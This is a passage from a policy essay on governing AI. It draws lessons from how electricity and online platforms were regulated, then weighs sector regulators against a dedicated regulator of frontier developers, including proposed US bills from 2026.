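### Smoke from power stations

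Pollution is a better test, because the smoke from power stations mixes with the smoke from factories and cars. Some cities passed smoke ordinances in the nineteenth century, but they could do little about smoke that blew in from elsewhere. The state commissions mainly worked to keep power cheap and reliable, and cheap power often came from coal. Congress did not set up strong national controls until it passed the Clean Air Act in 1970. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which began work that year, covers pollution from every industry.

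Local measurement nearly defeated the purpose of the 1970 Clean Air Act. The law limited pollution in ground-level air, and many utilities complied by building taller chimneys. The wind then carried their sulphur dioxide into other states and Canada, where it fell as acid rain. Utilities could truthfully report cleaner air nearby while lakes in New England and Ontario grew more acidic. In 1990, Congress capped the total sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit and let companies trade allowances under the cap. Power stations' emissions fell from about 16 million tons that year to less than 1 million in 2020, though cheap gas also helped by displacing coal.

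A fully empowered electricity regulator could possibly have dealt with acid rain without the EPA, because power stations produced about two-thirds of American sulphur dioxide in 1990 and capping them alone dealt with most of the problem. Even a perfect electricity regulator could not have controlled the harm from carbon dioxide, because power stations emit only about a quarter of America's greenhouse gases and the damage depends on total emissions worldwide. Of electricity's harms, this is the closest to gradual risk. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2007, 125 years after Pearl Street opened, that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, and successive administrations have since reversed each other's rules.

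### Section 230 and the division of work online

The internet began with even less central oversight. Engineers agreed on technical standards in voluntary groups, much as similar groups had written the electrical code, and American law left most responsibility for content with whoever posted it.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, grew out of two court cases. In 1991, a court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter that it carried but had not reviewed. In 1995, another court held that a rival service, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post, partly because it screened what users wrote. A company that tried to remove abuse therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that ignored it. Section 230 reversed this by letting online services remove material in good faith without becoming liable. It also bars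 courts from treating a service as the publisher of what somebody else posts on it. The protection does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property, and since 2018 it has had an exception for sex trafficking.

Existing agencies divided up the rest of internet regulation, each handling the online version of problems it already understood. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive practices and enforces a 1998 law on children's data. The Federal Communications Commission oversees the networks, although courts and successive administrations have long disagreed about how far its power over broadband goes. The Securities and Exchange Commission pursues share fraud on message boards, and the FDA pursues illegal online pharmacies.

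These arrangements can work well when an identifiable person causes the harm. Selling fake shares on a forum, for example, is much the same offence as selling them by telephone. The arrangements work less well when the harm comes from how a platform ranks and recommends millions of posts, most of them lawful. Leaving liability with whoever wrote each post then achieves little, because there may be no single post at fault.

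It is hard to tell how much harm of this kind platforms have done. Around the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed in chronological order for three months and detected no change in their political attitudes. This is good evidence against a large, quick effect on individuals, but weaker evidence about public debate as a whole, because these users still lived among friends, journalists and politicians who were responding to the ordinary feed.

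Market concentration was easier to observe, but authorities were slow to act. The Justice Department sued Google over its dominance in search in 2020, 22 years after the company was founded, and a judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The FTC brought a similar case against Meta and lost in 2025.

### System-wide duties in Europe

The European Union tried a different approach with the Digital Services Act of 2022. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year, these companies must assess the systemic risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and children. They must examine how the design of their services, including recommendation and advertising systems, contributes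 to these risks. They must then take measures to reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also requires risk assessments, but it covers a much wider range of services and a narrower range of harms. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act defines harm as physical or psychological. Before passing it, Parliament dropped proposed duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults. Such a law would be hard to apply to a slow decline in the quality of public debate.

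By the end of 2026, the EU system had produced many documents and a few substantial penalties. The board of national regulators and the Commission published their first joint report on the most common systemic risks in November 2025. The main categories included illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. A second report has followed, according to *DSA tracker #10* by the newsletter writer datalawgy.

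The first fine under the Act, €120 million in December 2025, went to X, formerly Twitter. The Commission found that X had breached transparency duties (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). For example, X's paid "blue checkmark" deceived users about who was behind an account, and its archive of advertisements was too unreliable for researchers to use. The case took two years (Alaphilippe, 2026, *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*). Although the Act is meant to make platforms more transparent, the Commission did not publish the decision, and outsiders could read it only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

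Two later fines concerned the risk assessments themselves, and both went to online marketplaces. Temu was fined €200 million in May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products on its site, as Mondaq's *European Commission Fines AliExpress €550million, Emphasising E-commerce Platforms' Responsibilities To Consumers* reports. AliExpress received the largest fine so far that July. According to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, the Commission found that AliExpress had not realistically compared the number of its moderators with their workload and had overlooked how its own recommendations and advertising promoted illegal goods. Its analysis also relied on a single metric that did not measure whether illegal listings were appearing or coming back. Counterfeits and unsafe toys stayed on sale for weeks after being flagged.

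The AliExpress case suggests that a regulator can get real information from a system-wide duty if it does its own checking. The company's assessment alone would have been misleading, which the Commission discovered partly by testing the platform directly. The process was also slow, as the Commission opened the case in March 2024 and the company had until October 2026 to submit a plan to fix the problems.

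Several other cases are still at the preliminary stage, so the companies can reply before the Commission decides. One concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). In another, the Commission objects that Temu punishes individual shops while the traders behind them keep selling through other shops (Rijo, 2026, *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%*). The European Commission (2026) also announced a preliminary finding against TikTok in November.

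None of the three fines concerned elections or public debate. Cases against marketplaces are easier to prove, because an official can buy a toy and show that it is unsafe, whereas there is no agreed measure of a healthy public debate. The Commission has come closer to addressing slow harms in its work on addictive design. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, identifies this work as a theme of the year's enforcement. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback could encourage compulsive use.

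Ofcom began with simpler failures. In October 2025, it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, including one for its risk assessment. That December, it fined a company that ran pornography sites £1 million for inadequate age checks.

### Did society manage without a dedicated regulator?

The time that passed before rules matched the scale of a harm varied enormously:

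| Harm | Counted from | First rules on a matching scale | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires from bad wiring | Pearl Street power station, 1882 | National Electrical Code, 1897 | 15 |
| Utilities' holding companies | First state commissions, 1907 | Federal power to break them up, 1935 | 28 |
| Cascading blackouts | Northeast blackout, 1965 | Energy Policy Act, 2005 | 40 |
| Air pollution from power stations | Pearl Street power station, 1882 | Clean Air Act, 1970 | 88 |
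| Systemic risks of online platforms | Section 230, 1996 | EU Digital Services Act, 2022 | 26 |

The starting dates are debatable. Few people in 1882 could have foreseen acid rain, and the large platforms did not exist in 1996. But moving each date by a decade would not change the general pattern, in which people dealt with local dangers quickly and dispersed ones late. The last row also makes the United States look better than it should, since the country still has no federal equivalent of the EU's law.

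Electricity had specialised regulators for most of its history, so it is only half true that society managed these technologies without a dedicated regulator. No government put one body in charge of every use of electricity, and little in the record suggests that one should have. The problem in 1965 was that the federal regulator had no power over reliability, which shows that creating an agency is not enough if the legislature leaves the important danger out of its remit.

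Most of the bodies that eventually dealt with the dispersed harms were responsible for a type of harm or a whole system. The EPA limits sulphur emissions from both power stations and smelters, and FERC's reliability standards apply to the bulk grid regardless of what customers plug into it. This pattern fits systemic oversight better than it fits a single agency for one technology.

Whether society coped with electricity's harms also depends on how much of the damage it could undo. Power returned within days after each blackout, so society could withstand the forty-year wait for mandatory standards, although the wait was expensive. But much of the carbon dioxide that power stations released during those forty years is still in the atmosphere.

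## The case for leaving AI to sector regulators

Defenders of sectoral oversight want AI governed much as electricity was, by many bodies with separate responsibilities. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay by two computer scientists for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is the fullest statement of their view. By "normal," Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive because firms and institutions change slowly. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

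### From harm to regulator

The argument for sector regulators starts with where harm occurs. Suppose a criminal has an AI model write a friendly email to an accountant and uses it to steal her password. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model cannot distinguish this email from ordinary marketing, because the harm lies in the rest of the criminal's plan, which the model has no information about. The best defences are therefore downstream of the model, in spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons, where they would rather control dangerous materials and equipment than the model.

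How much risk is acceptable also depends on the use. A model that misreads one document in a hundred may be good enough for a warehouse's delivery notes but not for drug doses. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic assessment of British policy, draws a similar contrast between medical decisions and supply-chain logistics. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a single field can be too broad a category. One insurer may use AI to decide claims and another only to turn scanned forms into text, and those two uses may differ more in risk than insurance does from some other industry. A law that classified all of insurance as "high-risk" would burden the second insurer for little benefit.

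The defenders argue that the regulator for each field is best placed to make these distinctions. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples shows why knowledge of the field matters. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, offered a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which meant that somebody had already spotted the problem. Anyone who knows how a ward treats sepsis could recognize this flaw. Still, the tool reached hospitals, so medical expertise did not ensure that anyone applied it in time.

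Wang and colleagues extend the argument to harms that general-purpose models have made more prominent. Copyright lawyers have spent decades developing tests to tell an original work from a copy, while specialists in biological weapons control materials and are willing to act before harm is certain. A single AI agency would need both kinds of expert and would have to reconcile their methods. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, a law firm's commentary, similarly warn that a central body could lack the specialist knowledge to understand how hospitals or solicitors use AI.

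The argument that sector regulators have the relevant expertise is weaker when the problem lies in the AI model itself. Health and financial regulators know their own sectors but may know little about how developers train a language model. In *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, MacCarthy (2023) describes a rival proposal, which he associates with the economist Anton Korinek, for a separate agency whose technical staff would advise all the other regulators. Such an agency could help sector regulators without replacing them.

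Another argument for sector regulators is that existing duties apply when AI is the tool. A bank that unlawfully discriminates among loan applicants breaks the law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. MacCarthy quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC): "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books." He also shows how a regulator can reach a supplier through its customers. New York City forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias, so vendors selling to those employers need tools that can get through an audit.

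More recently, when Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse in Britain in late 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reminded companies that consumer law applies in full to AI products. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer, which did not require an AI statute.

These cases show that existing law can apply to new products, but they are not quite cases of sectoral oversight. The FTC and the CMA police certain kinds of misconduct across most of the economy rather than overseeing one field of use. Defenders of the sectoral approach tend to count such bodies as support for their position because they predate AI and regulate conduct. That is reasonable, but it means the position depends in practice on some regulators that already work across sectors.

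Finally, laws that define their target by its technology tend to become outdated quickly. Some proposals single out models trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Wang and colleagues object that such a threshold can miss a cheap bot that spreads misinformation while catching a harmless climate model. Companies can also design around a technical definition. When European law singled out one method of altering a plant's genes, seed producers switched to others. A definition can also fit the wrong generation of technology. A New Mexico bill would have required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's output, which makes sense for a credit model with a few dozen inputs but very little sense for a chatbot. By contrast, a ban on discriminatory lending applies whatever technology lenders use, so it need not change when they replace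 that technology.

Defenders of sectoral regulation conclude that AI's generality is a reason to have many regulators rather than one. The British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in February 2026 that AI is a general-purpose technology, "which is why" the government favours regulation at the point of use for the vast majority of AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor go a little further and would ideally like some competition among regulators.

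This is a convincing argument about uses. The people who judge the clinic's notes should not be the people who judge the bank's loans. But it does not settle who should oversee the model that the clinic and the bank share. Even if harm always appears in a use, it may be cheaper to prevent somewhere else, just as a car maker can fix faulty brakes more cheaply than thousands of garages can. The defenders must also show that the important dangers cannot be dealt with well by overseeing the model. They have a good case for phishing, where the danger depends on what the criminal does next, but a weaker one for a fault that makes the model leave allergies out of patients' notes in every clinic that uses it.

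### Exceptions that defenders allow

Most writers who make this case still want governments to pay some attention to developers. Wang and colleagues would accept rules based on a model's technical features under three conditions: rules about uses are impractical for the danger in question; the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. They think catastrophic harm, such as help with a biological weapon, could justify such rules because a remedy afterwards may come too late. They also suggest that image generators might have to include filters against fake sexual images of real people, since anyone can make such images cheaply and instantly.

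Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think regulators are right to concentrate on use, but make an exception for rules that require transparency from developers. They leave military AI out of their analysis. Their support for having many regulators is conditional, since they list it among measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

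MacCarthy's position is narrower than his paper's title may suggest. He wants the United States to create a digital regulator for social media, search engines, online marketplaces, app stores and advertising technology. It would regulate AI within those industries, for instance by making social media companies assess the dangers of AI-generated content on their services. It would have no authority over AI in general or over companies that provide general-purpose systems. MacCarthy leaves open whether another agency should have that authority, so a supporter of developer-level regulation could agree with nearly all of his argument.

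In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan defended their view against the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted that AI was affecting the labour market slowly but thought its dangers justified "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. They replied that such action is extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They also doubted that limits on release would achieve much, because they estimated that models anyone can download were only months behind the best ones.

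They would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, hospitals, schools and power companies would get help finding and fixing their security flaws, and suppliers of synthetic biological material would screen orders better. These tasks naturally fall to many different agencies, so in principle resilience suits sectoral oversight well.

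Kapoor and Narayanan's version of the sectoral approach requires a good deal more of government than leaving regulators to carry on as before. They acknowledge that the federal government would have to legislate, provide money, coordinate its agencies and build early-warning systems, and that it is not known for doing any of this well. They also concede that slow adoption does not protect against deliberate misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first.

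### Britain and other governments

Britain has followed the sectoral approach since 2018, when the government rejected "blanket AI-specific regulation" and said that existing sector regulators were best placed to act. Its white paper of March 2023 set out a framework that focused on the context in which people deploy AI rather than on specific technologies. Regulators were to apply five principles within their own remits: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The regulators received no new powers to enforce these principles.

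*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* finds advantages in leaving AI to sector regulators. For example, the College of Policing could issue binding national guidance on live facial recognition without waiting for a new statute, whereas the European Union had to revise its draft AI Act when large language models arrived. But the article also warns that guidance is only as strong as the law behind it, and that the approach is most likely to fail with general-purpose systems that affect several sectors. The government had noticed this difficulty too, and its response to the white paper's consultation, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, has a section on the case for new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems.

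Ministers have since pressed regulators to encourage AI as well as oversee it. The law firm RPC's *UK AI regulation* describes the government's January 2025 action plan as steering regulators away from enforcement and towards promoting innovation in their sectors. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, the ministers Kendall and Kyle wrote to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan and report on its progress every year. According to Parallel Parliament, another minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that a single AI regulator, even one just for legal services, would risk duplicating the work of existing bodies.

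The regulators mostly like the design but say they cannot afford to carry it out. At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, and three of them gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. One witness, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, has had the same £17.1 million budget since 2012, which its chair described as equivalent to a 35 per cent cut. The witnesses thought existing equality law largely covered discrimination by AI, but much of their enforcement was reactive, and none of them could refuse to approve a new AI product before its release. They asked for a body to coordinate them and opposed a single super-regulator.

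Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the committee, compared AI with medicines and said that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. The comparison is less damaging to the case for sector regulators than it sounds, because a medicines regulator depends on each product having a stated use, which a general-purpose model lacks.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights was not persuaded by the regulators. Its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated AI regulation. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator with power to enforce the rules. The committee also objected that British law applies mainly when somebody deploys an AI system, which leaves responsibility with users while developers pass on their liability. The data protection regulator, by contrast,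 had told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

Much of the committee's case concerns regulators' limited capacity or gaps in oversight. Parliament could raise the equality regulator's budget, or let an existing regulator test products before release, and still have a sectoral system. It is less clear whether the lack of coordination can be fixed within such a system, because a coordinator with real power over the other regulators would begin to look like the single regulator that the government has resisted.

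The government has not changed its position. Just before the committee reported, the government declined to support a separate bill to ban superintelligent AI, though it was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). In its formal response to the committee that November, it did not commit to an AI bill or a statutory oversight body and said it would keep the framework under review.

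Within days, however, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* presents this as a response to how quickly the most advanced models are improving. Britain still leaves the uses of AI to existing regulators, but its government now also wants independent checks on developers.

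Other countries have made similar choices. South Africa's draft AI policy of 2026 gives existing sector regulators a leading role. India relied on existing laws and regulators in its November 2025 guidelines, then moved towards a dedicated statute in October and November 2026. That statute may still leave sector regulators in the lead role, since a horizontal law can set general duties and have each authority enforce them in its own field.

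### Whether slow harm leaves time to adjust

Gradual risk is a hard case for this position because the harm may be spread over many uses. The defenders' best answer is that slow harm gives each regulator time to adjust. If doctors begin to lose the habit of writing their own notes, the health regulator can require them to practise, as American aviation officials eventually required of pilots. The education authority can change its exams. Nobody needs to foresee the total effect, provided each regulator keeps correcting its own part.

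Most of the premises for this answer come from Narayanan and Kapoor. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products firms build with those methods, and the adoption of those products, and they expect adoption in important work to take decades. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

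They also take slow harms seriously, including growing inequality, concentrated power, the decline of the free press and the erosion of social trust. They write that if AI is a normal technology, these harms matter far more than the catastrophic dangers that get more attention.

The premise about speed has held up fairly well for American firms, about three-quarters of which still did not use AI in October 2026, but it is weaker for individuals. MacCarthy notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a pupil can have a chatbot write her essay without waiting for her school to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that many people with access don't use AI heavily, and that habits take time to change. That is probably right about most adults at work, but it is less reassuring about schoolwork, where a chatbot saves pupils effort the first time they use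 it.

Even if the harm is slow, time helps only if someone is responsible for noticing it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. New curbs followed, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too far. The sector adjusted well, but everyone in the market could see the fall as it happened.

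Their own account of social media is less encouraging. They grant that regulators have been slow to act on recommendation algorithms, and that the harms are so hard to attribute that research on them remains contested. In transport, by contrast, people can usually trace an accident to a product, and the company suffers at once. Cruise, a self-driving car company with a poorer safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Regulators had many years to deal with social media, but they lacked a clear signal that something had gone wrong and an authority responsible for looking for one.

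Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they recommend monitoring how people use AI, mandatory reporting of adverse events, and early-warning systems. A health regulator can run a reporting system for patients harmed by faulty notes, but it is not obvious which of the three authorities would run an early-warning system for a loss of skill across medicine, banking and teaching.

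Britain's record suggests that such a system does not appear by itself. In its 2023 white paper, the government promised central functions to watch for risks that cut across sectors, including an economy-wide risk register and a team to scan for future dangers. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* noted at the time that the government had said little about their resources or structure. More than three years later, the parliamentary committee still found nobody coordinating the regulators. The annual reports that ministers requested could help, but ministers asked regulators to report progress in supporting safe innovation rather than signs of accumulating harm.

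The Financial Conduct Authority has gone further in its own field, launching an online observatory in late 2026 that describes 150 uses of AI at more than 200 organisations. This is useful monitoring, but it covers only finance and is partly meant to help firms adopt AI. The health and education authorities could each produce something similar, but someone would still have to read the reports together to check for a loss of skill common to all three fields.

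Sobel has made a related argument. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, he said that waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving field leads governments to notice growing risks late, without having built the capacity to deal with them. Sobel was arguing for a single regulator, but his point applies just as well to a sectoral system in which no one is responsible for spotting new risks.

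Defenders of sectoral oversight can accept this without giving up much. A government could appoint a body to collect evidence from every sector and warn the regulators concerned, while leaving each decision to the regulator that knows the field. This would preserve the argument from expertise, but defenders would have to concede that sector regulators are not quite enough, because the new body would do the monitoring half of systemic oversight. A warning also may not help if each regulator's share of the harm is too small to act on, which a later section discusses.

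*Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) describes a similar body, the AI Authority that Holmes has proposed since 2023 as a member of the House of Lords. It would coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor systemic risks. The version of his bill introduced in March 2025 did not get past its first reading.

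## The case for a regulator of AI developers

A clinic, a bank and a school can answer to three different regulators and still buy their AI from the same company. AI has many uses, but few companies make the most advanced systems, known as frontier AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten in the United States. Supporters of developer-level regulation conclude that governments should treat AI developers as a sector of their own, since an official can watch ten companies far more easily than every use of AI in medicine, lending and teaching.

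Regulating AI developers could address some faults across many sectors at once. A fault in a shared model can affect clinics, banks and schools, and the developer may be able to correct it for all three. With electricity, licensing every maker of generators would not have let a government control faulty wiring in homes.

The list of developers is short mainly because of cost. For several years, developers improved their models chiefly by expanding pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that this takes scarce chips and energy, so a government that tracks those resources can tell which companies are scaling up. Researchers had also found "scaling laws", formulas that roughly predict a model's abilities from what goes into training it. A regulator could therefore know who would build the next powerful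 model and have some idea of its abilities. Both advantages weaken as developers find other ways to improve models.

### From algorithms to companies

Tutt (2016) began *An FDA For Algorithms*, his case for a new federal agency, with a crash in California that February. One of Google's self-driving cars had hit a bus, and Google's engineers were unsure how far the car was to blame. In the law-review article that followed in 2017, Tutt argued that criminal law and private lawsuits would not cope with the harm that complex algorithms can do, so certain classes of new algorithm should need an agency's approval before anyone could sell or distribute them. He likened them to complex drugs, which also work in ways that outsiders cannot easily inspect. But almost every industry uses algorithms, so his agency could have had a very broad remit.

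In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) limited their proposal to the most capable general-purpose models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies that such rules would cover.

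In 2024, Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, asked whether the agency's method, approval regulation, would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They doubted that a simple copy would work, because the "product" is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. They thought better testing methods could eventually ease some of these problems.

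The AI Now Institute objected on more practical grounds to the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in early proposals. When the White House adopted that figure in 2023, it was slightly higher than the number of operations used to train the largest model in use, so the rule exempted every system then affecting the public. The institute also warned that a new agency would overlap with existing ones, and that Congress would have to spell out the agency's powers. American judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes after a Supreme Court ruling in 2024.

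Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the focus on developers but think the model is the wrong unit to regulate. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which got better results largely by using more computing on each question before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

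Counting the operations is also difficult. Training runs often fail and restart, so a legislature would have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. It would also have to decide whether to include the computing used to produce artificial training data, and whether the rules cover models trained by a cheaper method that a developer used a covered model to invent. These questions can be answered, but two states could easily answer them differently, and companies would have reason to stay just under the threshold.

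Some dangers come from a company's conduct rather than from the properties of its models. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. The regulator would examine the company's security, testing and internal use of models, as well as the models themselves.

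Supporters of a developer regulator take finance as their precedent. A drug maker can rarely make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank can make a safe product risky overnight through bad management, so regulators supervise banks continuously. An AI service is more like the bank's product, because the developer can change it at any time. Continuous supervision of the developer is a good answer to the problem that approving one version of a model does not cover next week's version.

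A spending threshold has a flaw too, since it would miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, so legislators would not have to revise the rule as often. That is probably right about the largest developers but less certain about newcomers.

### The American bills of 2026

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, but the government was already intervening. In June it forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases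 on criteria it has not specified. Written rules would at least tell developers where they stand. The main proposals differ widely on what those rules should be:

| Proposal | Who it covers | What triggers action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | An imminent risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage, through listed causes | Secretary of Commerce |
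| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers, by revenue or research spending | A foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale, through a shorter list of causes | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of "covered foundation models" | A planned release, which starts a review for weapons and cyber dangers | National Security Agency |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Anyone developing "advanced" AI | Work on advanced AI, which needs a permit | Head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
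| National AI Charter framework | "AI companies", which it does not define | Operating as an AI company, or releasing a high-risk system | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for the rest |

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Every developer above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. A developer would count as "large" if its revenue exceeded $50 million and it had spent $1 billion or more on development over three years. Large developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an auditor to check that they follow it.

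The strictest duties would fall on companies that earn more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on development over the same period. Each would have to hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge every six months whether the company's safety practices are good enough. The standard resembles the FDA's, because the verifier would have to consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

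In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making new findings. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the model would stay suspended during the challenge unless the court ruled otherwise.

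Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but has found two weaknesses in its thresholds. A company could spend far more than $10 billion on research and still avoid the strictest tier because it had no revenue. The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall outside the law. After the 2024 ruling on deference, an official who tried to lower the threshold would probably lose in court.

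Anthropic's draft avoids the revenue problem. It is based on the company's June framework, which covers developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft is more restrictive about who may stop a model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend one, which would presumably prevent a repeat of what happened to Anthropic in June unless a judge agreed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

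The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine models before release. The review would take 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but they could release a model if the government missed its deadline, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The bill goes further than President Trump's June executive order, under which developers can volunteer models for government testing. It also covers the narrowest range of risks of the five proposals, since reviewers would check only whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

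Two proposals from the left of the Democratic Party would require permission to work on AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar of their bill, describes a ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and a pause on advanced development until a federal regulator is ready. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the new department's head would decide what counts as advanced and could change the definition. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

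Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the other, a framework that Jayapal has not yet turned into a bill. It borrows from national bank licensing. An AI company would need a charter, renewable every ten years, and would be legally required to identify and prevent "systemic risks and public harm". Its board would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

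### Committees and their remits

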